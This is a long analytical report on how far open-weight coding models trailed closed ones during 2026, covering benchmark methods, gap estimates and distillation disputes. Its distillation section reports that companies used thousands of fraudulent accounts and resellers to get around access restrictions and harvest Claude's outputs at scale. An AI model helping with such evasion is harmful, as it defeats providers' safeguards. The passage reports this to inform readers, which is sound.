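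GLM-5.1 scored 69.0 on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1 in Codex. GLM-5.1 scored 5.5 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus-2.

Z.ai advertised GLM 5.1's benchmark scores and also how long it could work on a task. The company said its earlier models made quick gains with familiar techniques and then stalled, however long they ran. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* reports that the new model could work on one task for up to eight hours, checking interim results and changing its approach hundreds of times.

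### How followers close the gap

A laboratory that copies a method knows it works before spending computing power on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that OpenAI and Google, which have a great deal of computing power, developed many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models. It expects laboratories with less to catch up more by copying such innovations than by making their own. The open-weight developers also copy one another, since they publish much of their work. GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, uses a technique from DeepSeek called sparse attention. It compares each new token with a limited number of earlier ones, rather than with all of them as an ordinary model does, which saves a lot of computation in an agent's long sessions.

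The mixture-of-experts design also reduces the computation needed for training. According to Z.ai's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, GLM-4.5 trained on 23 trillion tokens and GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion, while the number of weights grew from 355 to 744 billion. GLM-5 uses only 40 billion of them for each token. By Epoch AI's rule of six operations per token for each weight in use, its first stage of training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

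Reinforcement learning in sandboxed coding tasks probably contributed most to turning these models into agents. A developer takes a public repository as it was before a bug fix, removes the tests for that fix, and places it in a sandbox, a sealed environment on a server. The model reads files, changes them and runs commands until it submits a patch. A program then runs the hidden tests, and the training algorithm favours the attempts that pass, as it did with R1's contest problems. This needs no human graders or answers from another model, and GitHub supplies the repositories and bug fixes. For this reason, Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expected coding to be the one field where open models would stay close behind.

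The practical difficulty is that one attempt may take two minutes and another an hour, and if the trainer waits for the slowest, a lot of expensive hardware sits idle. Z.ai wrote a system called slime in which some machines keep producing attempts while others update the weights. It published the system, so other developers can use it too.

This kind of training rewards a model for passing tests, and METR's reviewers rejected about half of the patches that passed. A developer who wants code that maintainers will accept needs an additional signal, such as style grades from a person or another model.

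### The distillation dispute

Developers that are behind can also train their models on a closed model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way, and in February 2026 both accused Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs.

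Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave numbers. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
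| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. The companies sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which would make useful training data. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses and other request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

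None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, after American claims that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence for the claims. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Three weeks later OpenAI also accused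 Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Even if every accusation is true, the disclosures don't show how much distillation helped. Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, but it published no measurement. It also competes with them and used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

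The closest thing to an estimate of distillation's effect comes from Nathan Lambert, who works on Ai2's Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. His article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. By comparison, Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion. So MiniMax and Moonshot may have had enough data for a meaningful improvement, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference. Lambert warned that volume is a crude measure, because training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse for reasons nobody can predict. He didn't think distillation was a crucial factor, and doubted that anyone could easily convert its effect into months of progress.

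Lambert later explained, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that distillation helps most in the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, especially when a model enters a field where it is weak. About a million prompts with good answers, including the reasoning, can give the model a start. In the long reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model has to produce its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and the teacher can be an open-weight model. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) also accepts that distillation gives a model's reasoning a fast start, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress.

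The Vals AI scores loosely fit this view. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted and DeepSeek for about 1%, but DeepSeek V4 scored 3.2 points higher than MiniMax-M2.5. However, DeepSeek's model came out two months later, and Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service. A proper test would require training the same model with and without the borrowed answers. The accused companies are best placed to run that experiment but have little reason to publish the results.

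### What keeps them behind

Lambert thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly more resources for training and research than the open-weight developers. China's chip shortage hurts most in reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating attempts at tasks. Distillation partly makes up for the shortage, because a company that can't buy enough chips can still buy answers from a model that runs on someone else's chips. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and Epoch AI suspects that this is partly why most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there.

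User data gives closed developers another advantage. Within the limits of its privacy terms, the maker of a closed coding tool can see which kinds of task its agent fails at and which edits programmers undo. A model that runs on a customer's own machine sends nothing back. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek collect some of this information by selling access to their own models, but not from customers who use another inference provider.

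Closed companies can also withhold their best model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Competitors can't distil such a model, but its maker can train the next public model on its answers. The score gap also excludes private models, so it understates the real distance for as long as they stay private. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects withholding models to cause only a temporary setback for laboratories that rely on distillation, worst for the independent ones, and to have little effect on large companies with their own data.

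Lambert called the outcome "perpetual catch-up". Every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts claims that the gap has almost closed, as GLM-5 did in February 2026, and then the closed companies release something better. He put the gap in general ability at about six months and thought it was holding steady, and that it would most likely be six to nine months in future. He was surprised that it was so small when the companies' resources were so unequal. One explanation he considered is that ability grows with the logarithm of computing power. If each tenfold increase brings the same improvement, a company with ten times as much computing power is only one such improvement ahead.

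Lambert also suspected that public benchmarks overstate how good open models are, because the American companies know better which abilities matter to users and the benchmarks are easier to train for. Florian Brand, who reviews new open models with him at Interconnects, believes they are closer to the closed ones in practice than Lambert does. He argues, in part, that developers train their models in harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode, while the best-known comparisons run them with a command line, a simple loop and a fixed token limit. Brand wants each model tested with the harness and prompts that suit it best.

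## 2026 estimates of the gap: why they run from four months to ten

Three groups published estimates of the gap in spring 2026. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The researchers who run WeirdML, the test built on strange datasets, combined 17 benchmarks and got four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

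These are all estimates of general ability, in which programming is one subject among several:

| Estimate | Models compared | Share of code | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Part of a broad index | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese and American | One subject of five | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Chinese and American | One subject of four | About 6 months |
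| 17 benchmarks, public tests | Open-weight and closed | Two tests of nine | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | Open-weight and closed | Two tests of eight | 8 to 10 months |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests, because open-weight models do better on well-known public ones. The rest comes from the rules for deciding when an open model has caught up.

### Epoch AI's 5% rule

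Epoch AI's index gives each model one score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 about 158. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time between the two dates, and Epoch's 2026 estimate of four months is the average lag.

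Epoch uses the bootstrap to decide what counts as "significantly better". It draws benchmark results at random from its full collection, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has a new collection of the same size, in which some results repeat and others are missing. It then recalculates the index from the new collection and repeats the process many times. An open-weight model counts as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these resamples, even if it loses in all the others.

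The lag of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on whether a model must outscore a rival to count as level with it. Kimi scored 151.6 (uncertainty range 148.4 to 159.3), while Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5 (150.8 to 161.4). If Kimi needed the higher score, it was at least five months behind on release. But the two ranges overlap widely. Suppose Kimi beat Gemini 3 Pro, and also GPT-5.2 Pro at 154.2, in 6% of the resamples, and that this was enough to count as level with both. Its lag would then be two and a half months, measured from 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out with scores above 155. Over the whole period, requiring the higher score raises Epoch's average lag from four months to six.

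Six months is the better single estimate, because it compares the most likely score of each model. Four months is the gap to the newest closed model that the data cannot clearly separate from the open one. The 5% rule also favors models with few results, because their scores vary more between resamples, which makes it easier to come out ahead in 5% of them. New open-weight models often have few results. In October 2025 Epoch had too few to score gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, or MiniMax-M2, and its 2026 data list DeepSeek V4 Pro without a score. Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight therefore describe different open models.

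The increase from three months to four since Epoch AI's previous estimate is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Epoch calculated the earlier figure differently, by measuring how long open models took to reach each score level after closed ones and averaging over the levels. For January 2023 to October 2025, this gave 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which includes four. The average gap in points was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14, compared with 8 points and an interval of 7 to 11 in 2026. The gap also varied widely during the earlier period. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared.

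Epoch AI thinks that four months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the index leaves out closed models that their makers have not released. Epoch AI's later estimates for single subjects were longer, at about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs in September 2026 and six to seven months on hacking tasks in October, though neither tests ordinary programming.

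### CAISI's ability scale

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare students and exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

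$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

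CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and the small closed model GPT-5.4 mini 749. The lead of GPT-5.5 over V4 is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds are $3^{2.3}$, or about 12 times as high. (CAISI's July report describes the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which gives about 14.)

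A twelvefold difference in odds can produce a large or small gap in benchmark scores, depending on how hard the tasks are. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a 58% chance on a task that V4 solves 10% of the time, 93% on one that V4 solves half the time, and 99% on one that V4 solves 90% of the time. The gap is therefore 48 points on the hardest of these tasks and 9 on the easiest. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 95% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, so those tests are almost no use for measuring the distance between them.

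CAISI found V4's ability similar to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's report put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of benchmarks, since V4 did worse on several hard tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Readers might distrust CAISI because it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

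CAISI's combined score is not necessarily the right one. In May, Brand and Lambert pointed out that three tests account for most of V4's deficit: CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges), ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) and PortBench (a programming test that CAISI wrote itself). CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, and divides each subject's weight equally among its tests. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each, so each of those tests counts for a fifth of the total, as much as the three mathematics tests together. PortBench counts for a tenth. If those weights apply to the nine tests that V4 took, these three make up half of its score.

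Two of the three also had technical weaknesses. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest from the item-response model. It also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the test's maintainers, but its method also gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lower scores than the official ones, so it did not obviously favour closed models. Brand and Lambert saw a gap of three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1 on Epoch's index, which also uses item response theory, but they considered both measures incomplete.

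CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2 and added a second hacking test, so the measure of hacking ability no longer depended on a single benchmark. By then the best open-weight model was six months behind. The drop from eight months to six may come partly from the change in tests and partly from a better model, but the two reports do not contain enough information to separate these effects.

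CAISI's charts compare the best Chinese models with the best American ones. This is nearly the same as comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because in this period the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and the strongest American ones were closed. However, some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

### SWE-bench Verified against PortBench

CAISI's two software tests show most clearly how the choice of benchmark affects the estimated gap. SWE-bench Verified is public, and its tasks have leaked into training data, while PortBench is held out. In PortBench, the model receives the source code of a command-line tool (a program run by typing its name in a terminal) and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes, so a half-working program earns partial credit.

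On the public test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench they scored 44% and 78%, so a gap of 7 points became one of 34. The April and July reports together cover seven models:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, restricted) | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87% | 61% | 26 |
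| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 73% | 41% | 32 |

PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones much better than SWE-bench Verified does, and in 2026 the open-weight models were among the weaker ones. Their drop between the two tests therefore does not prove that the Chinese developers trained on SWE-bench Verified or specially prepared for it. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, scored almost the same as V4 on both tests and fell just as far between them. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 17 points on PortBench.

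PortBench tasks also require writing a complete program, whereas most SWE-bench Verified repairs change a few lines. Vals AI's scores show that open-weight models trailed on the longest SWE-bench Verified repairs, even though those tasks were public. Some of the PortBench gap therefore probably comes from the length of the work and would remain if CAISI published the tasks.

Tests of hacking support this explanation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, on 70 short tasks. In a simulated network attack, which requires chaining many steps together, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse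 than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months old and had not been the best closed model at hacking even at its release.

The PortBench scores give only a lower limit on the lag in code. The oldest closed model in the table that clearly outscored GLM-5.2 is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind when it came out in June. A precise figure would need scores for the closed models of 2025. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 had in April. CAISI reports 41.7% (±4.5) for GLM-5.2 and 43.8% (±5.4) for V4. The overall lag therefore fell from about eight months to six without any visible progress on PortBench.

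Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for code, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The table also gives an idea of how much the closed companies' restricted models affect the gap. Comparisons of public models leave out Claude Mythos Preview. Including it would widen V4's deficit from 7 points to 16 on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 34 to 36 on PortBench. Including it makes a larger difference in hacking. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

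CAISI had found open-weight models behind closed ones on software before it used PortBench. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen, and measured 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 had come out five and a half months before Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lag on that test was longer than five and a half months.

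The same evaluation also shows that scores can depend on the set-up. CAISI gave the original DeepSeek-R1 25.4%, about half the 49.2% DeepSeek had reported. For the May 2025 update it measured 44.6%, between DeepSeek's own 57.6% and Epoch AI's 33%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of its prompts, harness and token limits.

### Would a better harness close the gap?

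CAISI runs its coding tests in a simple agent loop with a fixed token budget of one million for each PortBench task and half that for SWE-bench Verified, weighting different kinds of token differently. Florian Brand objects that such set-ups hold models back, because developers train them in richer harnesses. As an example of what simple set-ups miss, Brand and Lambert cite the port of Bun, a large JavaScript toolkit, to another programming language. The port changed about a million lines, at a time when some benchmarks suggested that models could not port applications.

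The Bun example is good evidence that benchmarks can understate what models do, but weaker evidence about the gap, because Jarred Sumner, the engineer who made the port, used Claude, a closed model. GPT-5.5 reached 78% on PortBench in CAISI's simple loop, so the loop doesn't make the task impossible. A better harness would close the gap only if it helped open-weight models much more than closed ones.

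That could happen, since a weaker model may need more help from its harness. But switching harnesses changed an open-weight model's score by at most 7.5 points in Dan and colleagues' tests. A gain that size would leave most of a 34-point gap. Those tests used repair tasks, though, and nobody in these studies ran PortBench in a different harness.

Prompts also affect scores. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. Testers who give every model the same plain prompt may therefore underestimate a model whose developer expects a particular format.

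### Seventeen benchmarks and about 110 thresholds

The WeirdML analysis sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5 points from 5% upwards. Each data point is the time between the release of the first closed model to cross a threshold and the release of the first open-weight model to cross it. For example, where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a threshold and DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model, the data point is about 4.3 months. If the same pair of models comes up at several thresholds of one benchmark, it is counted once.

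Each data point also needs a date, which can be chosen in two ways. The backward-looking view dates the 4.3-month gap to January 2025, when the open model arrived, and measures how old the closed models are that today's open ones match. The forward-looking view dates it to September 2024 and measures how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. People usually want to know the second, but recent data gives a biased estimate of it. In May 2026, for example, a closed model from March could have data points only for thresholds that open models had reached within two months. Slower cases would be missing from the average, so the gap would seem to be closing. The researchers therefore chose the backward-looking view.

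A reader pointed out a drawback of that choice in the discussion of the study. One data point put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind, although closed models much newer than that were only slightly better. This happens because the study counts every gap an open model closes, including old ones. Suppose that closed models crossed 30% in January, 35% in March and 40% in June, and that no open model passed 30% until one scored 41% in October. The study would record lags of nine, seven and four months for that model, an average of 6.7. By the definition of lag used for Epoch AI's index, the model is four months behind. The threshold method measures how long gaps last before an open model closes them, which tends to give a larger number than the current distance to the frontier.

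The study took almost all its data from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Its estimate of four to six months on public tests also agrees with Epoch's estimates of four months and, by a stricter measure, six. The larger estimate comes from the eight private tests. On both sets of tests, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the common trend is more convincing than the trend in either set alone. It contradicts the narrowing that UK AISI found in hacking. Counting only Chinese open models made little difference after July 2024.

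The 17 tests vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI ran three of the public ones itself, under the same conditions for every model. Scores on three others, which test school mathematics or general knowledge, come largely from developers' own reports or submissions. The two public code tests, Aider's and Terminal-Bench, also rely on submitted results, with harnesses or settings that differ from model to model. Developers usually report results obtained under favourable conditions, but since developers of both open and closed models do this, its effect on the gap is hard to predict.

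Some of the private tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and companies with closed models received ARC-AGI puzzles through their APIs when the maintainers tested those models. If closed models gained from this, they crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the gap measured on private tests is too large.

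Luck has a similar effect, known as the winner's curse, because the first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its true ability. Suppose a model slightly below the threshold has a 20% chance of crossing it by luck. If testers run three closed models of that ability, the chance that at least one crosses is 49%, compared with 20% for a single open model. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, so this probably widens the measured gap somewhat. The researchers mention the problem but do not correct for it.

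Few benchmarks cover every important model, so the researchers also had to account for missing results. For each threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the models that crossed it first would still have been first if the benchmark had tested all the relevant ones. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to include a data point it had rejected. These decisions are public, but another team might make them differently, and changing a few dozen of the roughly 110 data points would affect the estimate.

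### Faults at inference providers

Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid the Chinese developers' own services. They often use inference providers that promise not to store data, but some of these providers run the models badly, which lowers the models' scores. This affects private tests more than public ones, so it may explain some of the difference between estimates of four to six months and estimates of eight to ten.

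An open-weight model's score can depend heavily on which provider runs it. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 on a set of difficult science questions through 15 providers. The model scored about 80% through Together and Fireworks but less than 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. The causes included cut-off answers, settings that did not reach the model, and lower token limits than advertised. Newer models tended to be affected more than established ones, so early comparisons with a new open-weight model are especially risky. A careful tester would notice a 40-point drop but might miss one of three or four points.

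CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights of V4 and GLM-5.2 and running them on machines it rented, with the developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2 it used 8-bit weights, as Z.ai also seems to do for its customers. It checked its setup by reproducing the developers' published scores on science questions and, for GLM-5.2, on a mathematics contest. Provider faults therefore can't explain the 34 points on PortBench. But question-and-answer tests would not reveal errors in the format of tool requests, which caused many of the failures Moonshot AI found at Kimi's providers and matter a great deal to a coding agent.

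### Why public tests favour open-weight models

The WeirdML researchers suspect that open-weight developers either fail to remove benchmark data from their training sets or tune their models to the public tests. In July, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly thought that Kimi K3's high scores came with some brittleness, as if tuning for benchmarks had harmed its performance elsewhere. He offered no measurement, and his company competes with Moonshot.

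*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) offers an explanation that involves no cheating. American companies pay very large sums for new training environments, the sealed tasks in which a model practises through reinforcement learning. Developers that follow them, many of them Chinese, later buy the same environments at a steep discount. They have good reason to choose ones that resemble popular benchmarks, because strong scores attract attention. Once a kind of test has been popular for a year, these developers can train for it cheaply, while private and unusual tests stay difficult. Lambert also noticed weaknesses in open-weight coding agents that the popular tests miss. The agents handled long conversations less well, and he had to restart them more often than Claude or Codex.

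Closed models can also look better in tests than in use, so public benchmarks are an uncertain guide to either kind of model. Lambert's example is Gemini 3, which had excellent scores but which few people chose for work with agents.

The 17-benchmark study can't isolate the effect of keeping tests private, because its public and private tests cover different subjects. The private ones include visual puzzles, trick questions and research mathematics, while many of the public ones test school mathematics and general knowledge. All three tests in the study's reasoning category are private, and that category has the largest gap. The private tests closest to programming are WeirdML and a METR measure of how long a software task a model can complete. Neither has a public counterpart with similar tasks, so the study can't isolate the effect for code either.

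A clean comparison would split a set of new programming tasks randomly in half, publish one half, wait a year and then test new models on both. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has a structure that would allow this, with 24 of its 100 tasks released in November 2026 and 76 kept secret. In each task, an engineer describes a change to an open-source project. The median description is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Graders give partial credit but fail any change that a maintainer would refuse to merge.

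Seven models each attempted the tasks five times in one harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too close to separate. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 32% and 34%, level with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and xAI's closed Grok 4.6. It trailed Opus 5.5 by more than 33 points, about the same as V4 Pro's deficit on PortBench. But Flash is DeepSeek's line of smaller models, so an open-weight model could probably do better. The closed models differed from one another by almost as much, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 40.0%.

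## June to December 2026: the gap now and the forecasts tested against it

In the second half of 2026, open-weight models matched the best closed ones on some coding tests but stayed far behind on others. In a table that Amazon (2026) published with its Ergo model on 1 December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of tasks on DeepSWE, a public test, more than any closed model listed. The same table covers a set of very long tasks from Amazon's own work, which no outside developer could train on. On those, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 72.6% and the best open-weight model 20.5%. One forecast from that summer had the gap reaching zero around 3 December, and another analysis had it closing twice as fast in every new era. Whether either looks right depends a good deal on the test used.

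### From GLM-5.2 to Ergo

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in June. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July but at first only sold access to it, promising the weights for 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 did real work. K3 was also much bigger and more expensive than its predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 had 2.8 trillion weights, against 753 billion for GLM-5.2, and cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis general index, about three times as much as GLM-5.2.

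K3 did very well at building web pages but was weak at terminal tasks. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, it went straight to first place on a leaderboard run by the company Arena, where developers pick the better of two models' attempts at the same web-development task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3 scored 13% when tested by Artificial Analysis, a result Franzen (2026) quotes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released by late August, scored 36.9% on that test in Amazon's runs.

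Moonshot AI began selling K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, carried out jointly across hundreds of kinds of work. Mistral AI released the weights of Large 4 in late October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

### Level on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Three organisations have published scores for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and they agree to within four points:

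| | Moonshot AI | Amazon | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7% | 63.3% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 66.4% | 65.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | – | 65.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 58.2% | 58.3% | – |
| Ergo | – | 46.2% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8% | 36.9% | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | – | 30.1% | – |

Moonshot and Amazon both have products to sell, but Amazon's competes with Moonshot's, so Amazon had no reason to flatter K3.1 Pro. Amazon took its figures for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 from an independent leaderboard. Franzen points out that Moonshot's comparison mixes its own runs with scores obtained elsewhere under different conditions, so a lead of a point or two in either direction means nothing here. K3.1 Pro is level with the best closed models on this test.

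It rose to that score from 13% in about three months, without a new base model. Version 4.0 of the test came out in August, after K3, so Moonshot could have prepared K3.1 Pro for it but not K3. That fits Lambert's explanation of why followers do well on popular public tests. But closed models improved by about as much. In Amazon's table, GPT-5.5, from April, scored 13.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.8%, while their successors passed 58%. More likely, any developer that did enough reinforcement learning that autumn could train a model to do this kind of work.

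K3.1 Pro's other gains suggest that Moonshot improved the model's ability to act more than its knowledge. In the Artificial Analysis results that Franzen lists, K3.1 Pro scored 15 points higher than K3 on a test of automated office work. Its score rose only from 59% to 61% on SciCode, which tests scientific coding without a terminal session, and from 23% to 25% on a physics test.

The Terminal-Bench team also runs a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks that scientists took from their own research. Only part of the work is programming. Kimi K3 solved 7.1% of the tasks, GLM-5.3 8.1% and Claude Opus 5, the best model on the team's leaderboard, 30.0%. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro solves 38.1%, which would have been a record in the summer. But Opus 5.5 solves 63.3% and GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, and Amazon reports 70.2% for Fable 5.2.

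On Terminal-Bench-Science, the score gap is large but the lag is short. K3.1 Pro is 25 to 30 points behind October's closed leaders, but within two points of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September and scored 40.0% in Moonshot's table. The closed companies more than doubled the best score within a few months, so a developer two months behind them was far behind in points.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have identical scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but are nine points apart on the science test in Amazon's table, so anyone choosing a model from Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone would miss the difference. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) already calls Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated. The test no longer seems to separate the best models, although they still fail a third of its tasks.

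### Amazon's seven coding tests

Amazon ran Ergo and its rivals on four public coding tests and on three sets of tasks from its own businesses, which range from retail to chip design. It says it kept the data for its own tasks out of training. "AI SWE" contains general software tasks, "Ultra Long Horizon" contains very long ones, and "Code Quality" uses graders who score the code against a list of criteria instead of only running tests.

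| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model | Closed lead over best open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 59.1 | Fable 5.2, 75.2 | −2.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 30.1 | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 | 1.9 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 15.8 | Fable 5.2, 69.9 | 38.4 |
| ProgramBench (public) | 23.5 | 24.1 | 14.8 | 12.7 | Opus 5.5, 68.8 | 44.7 |
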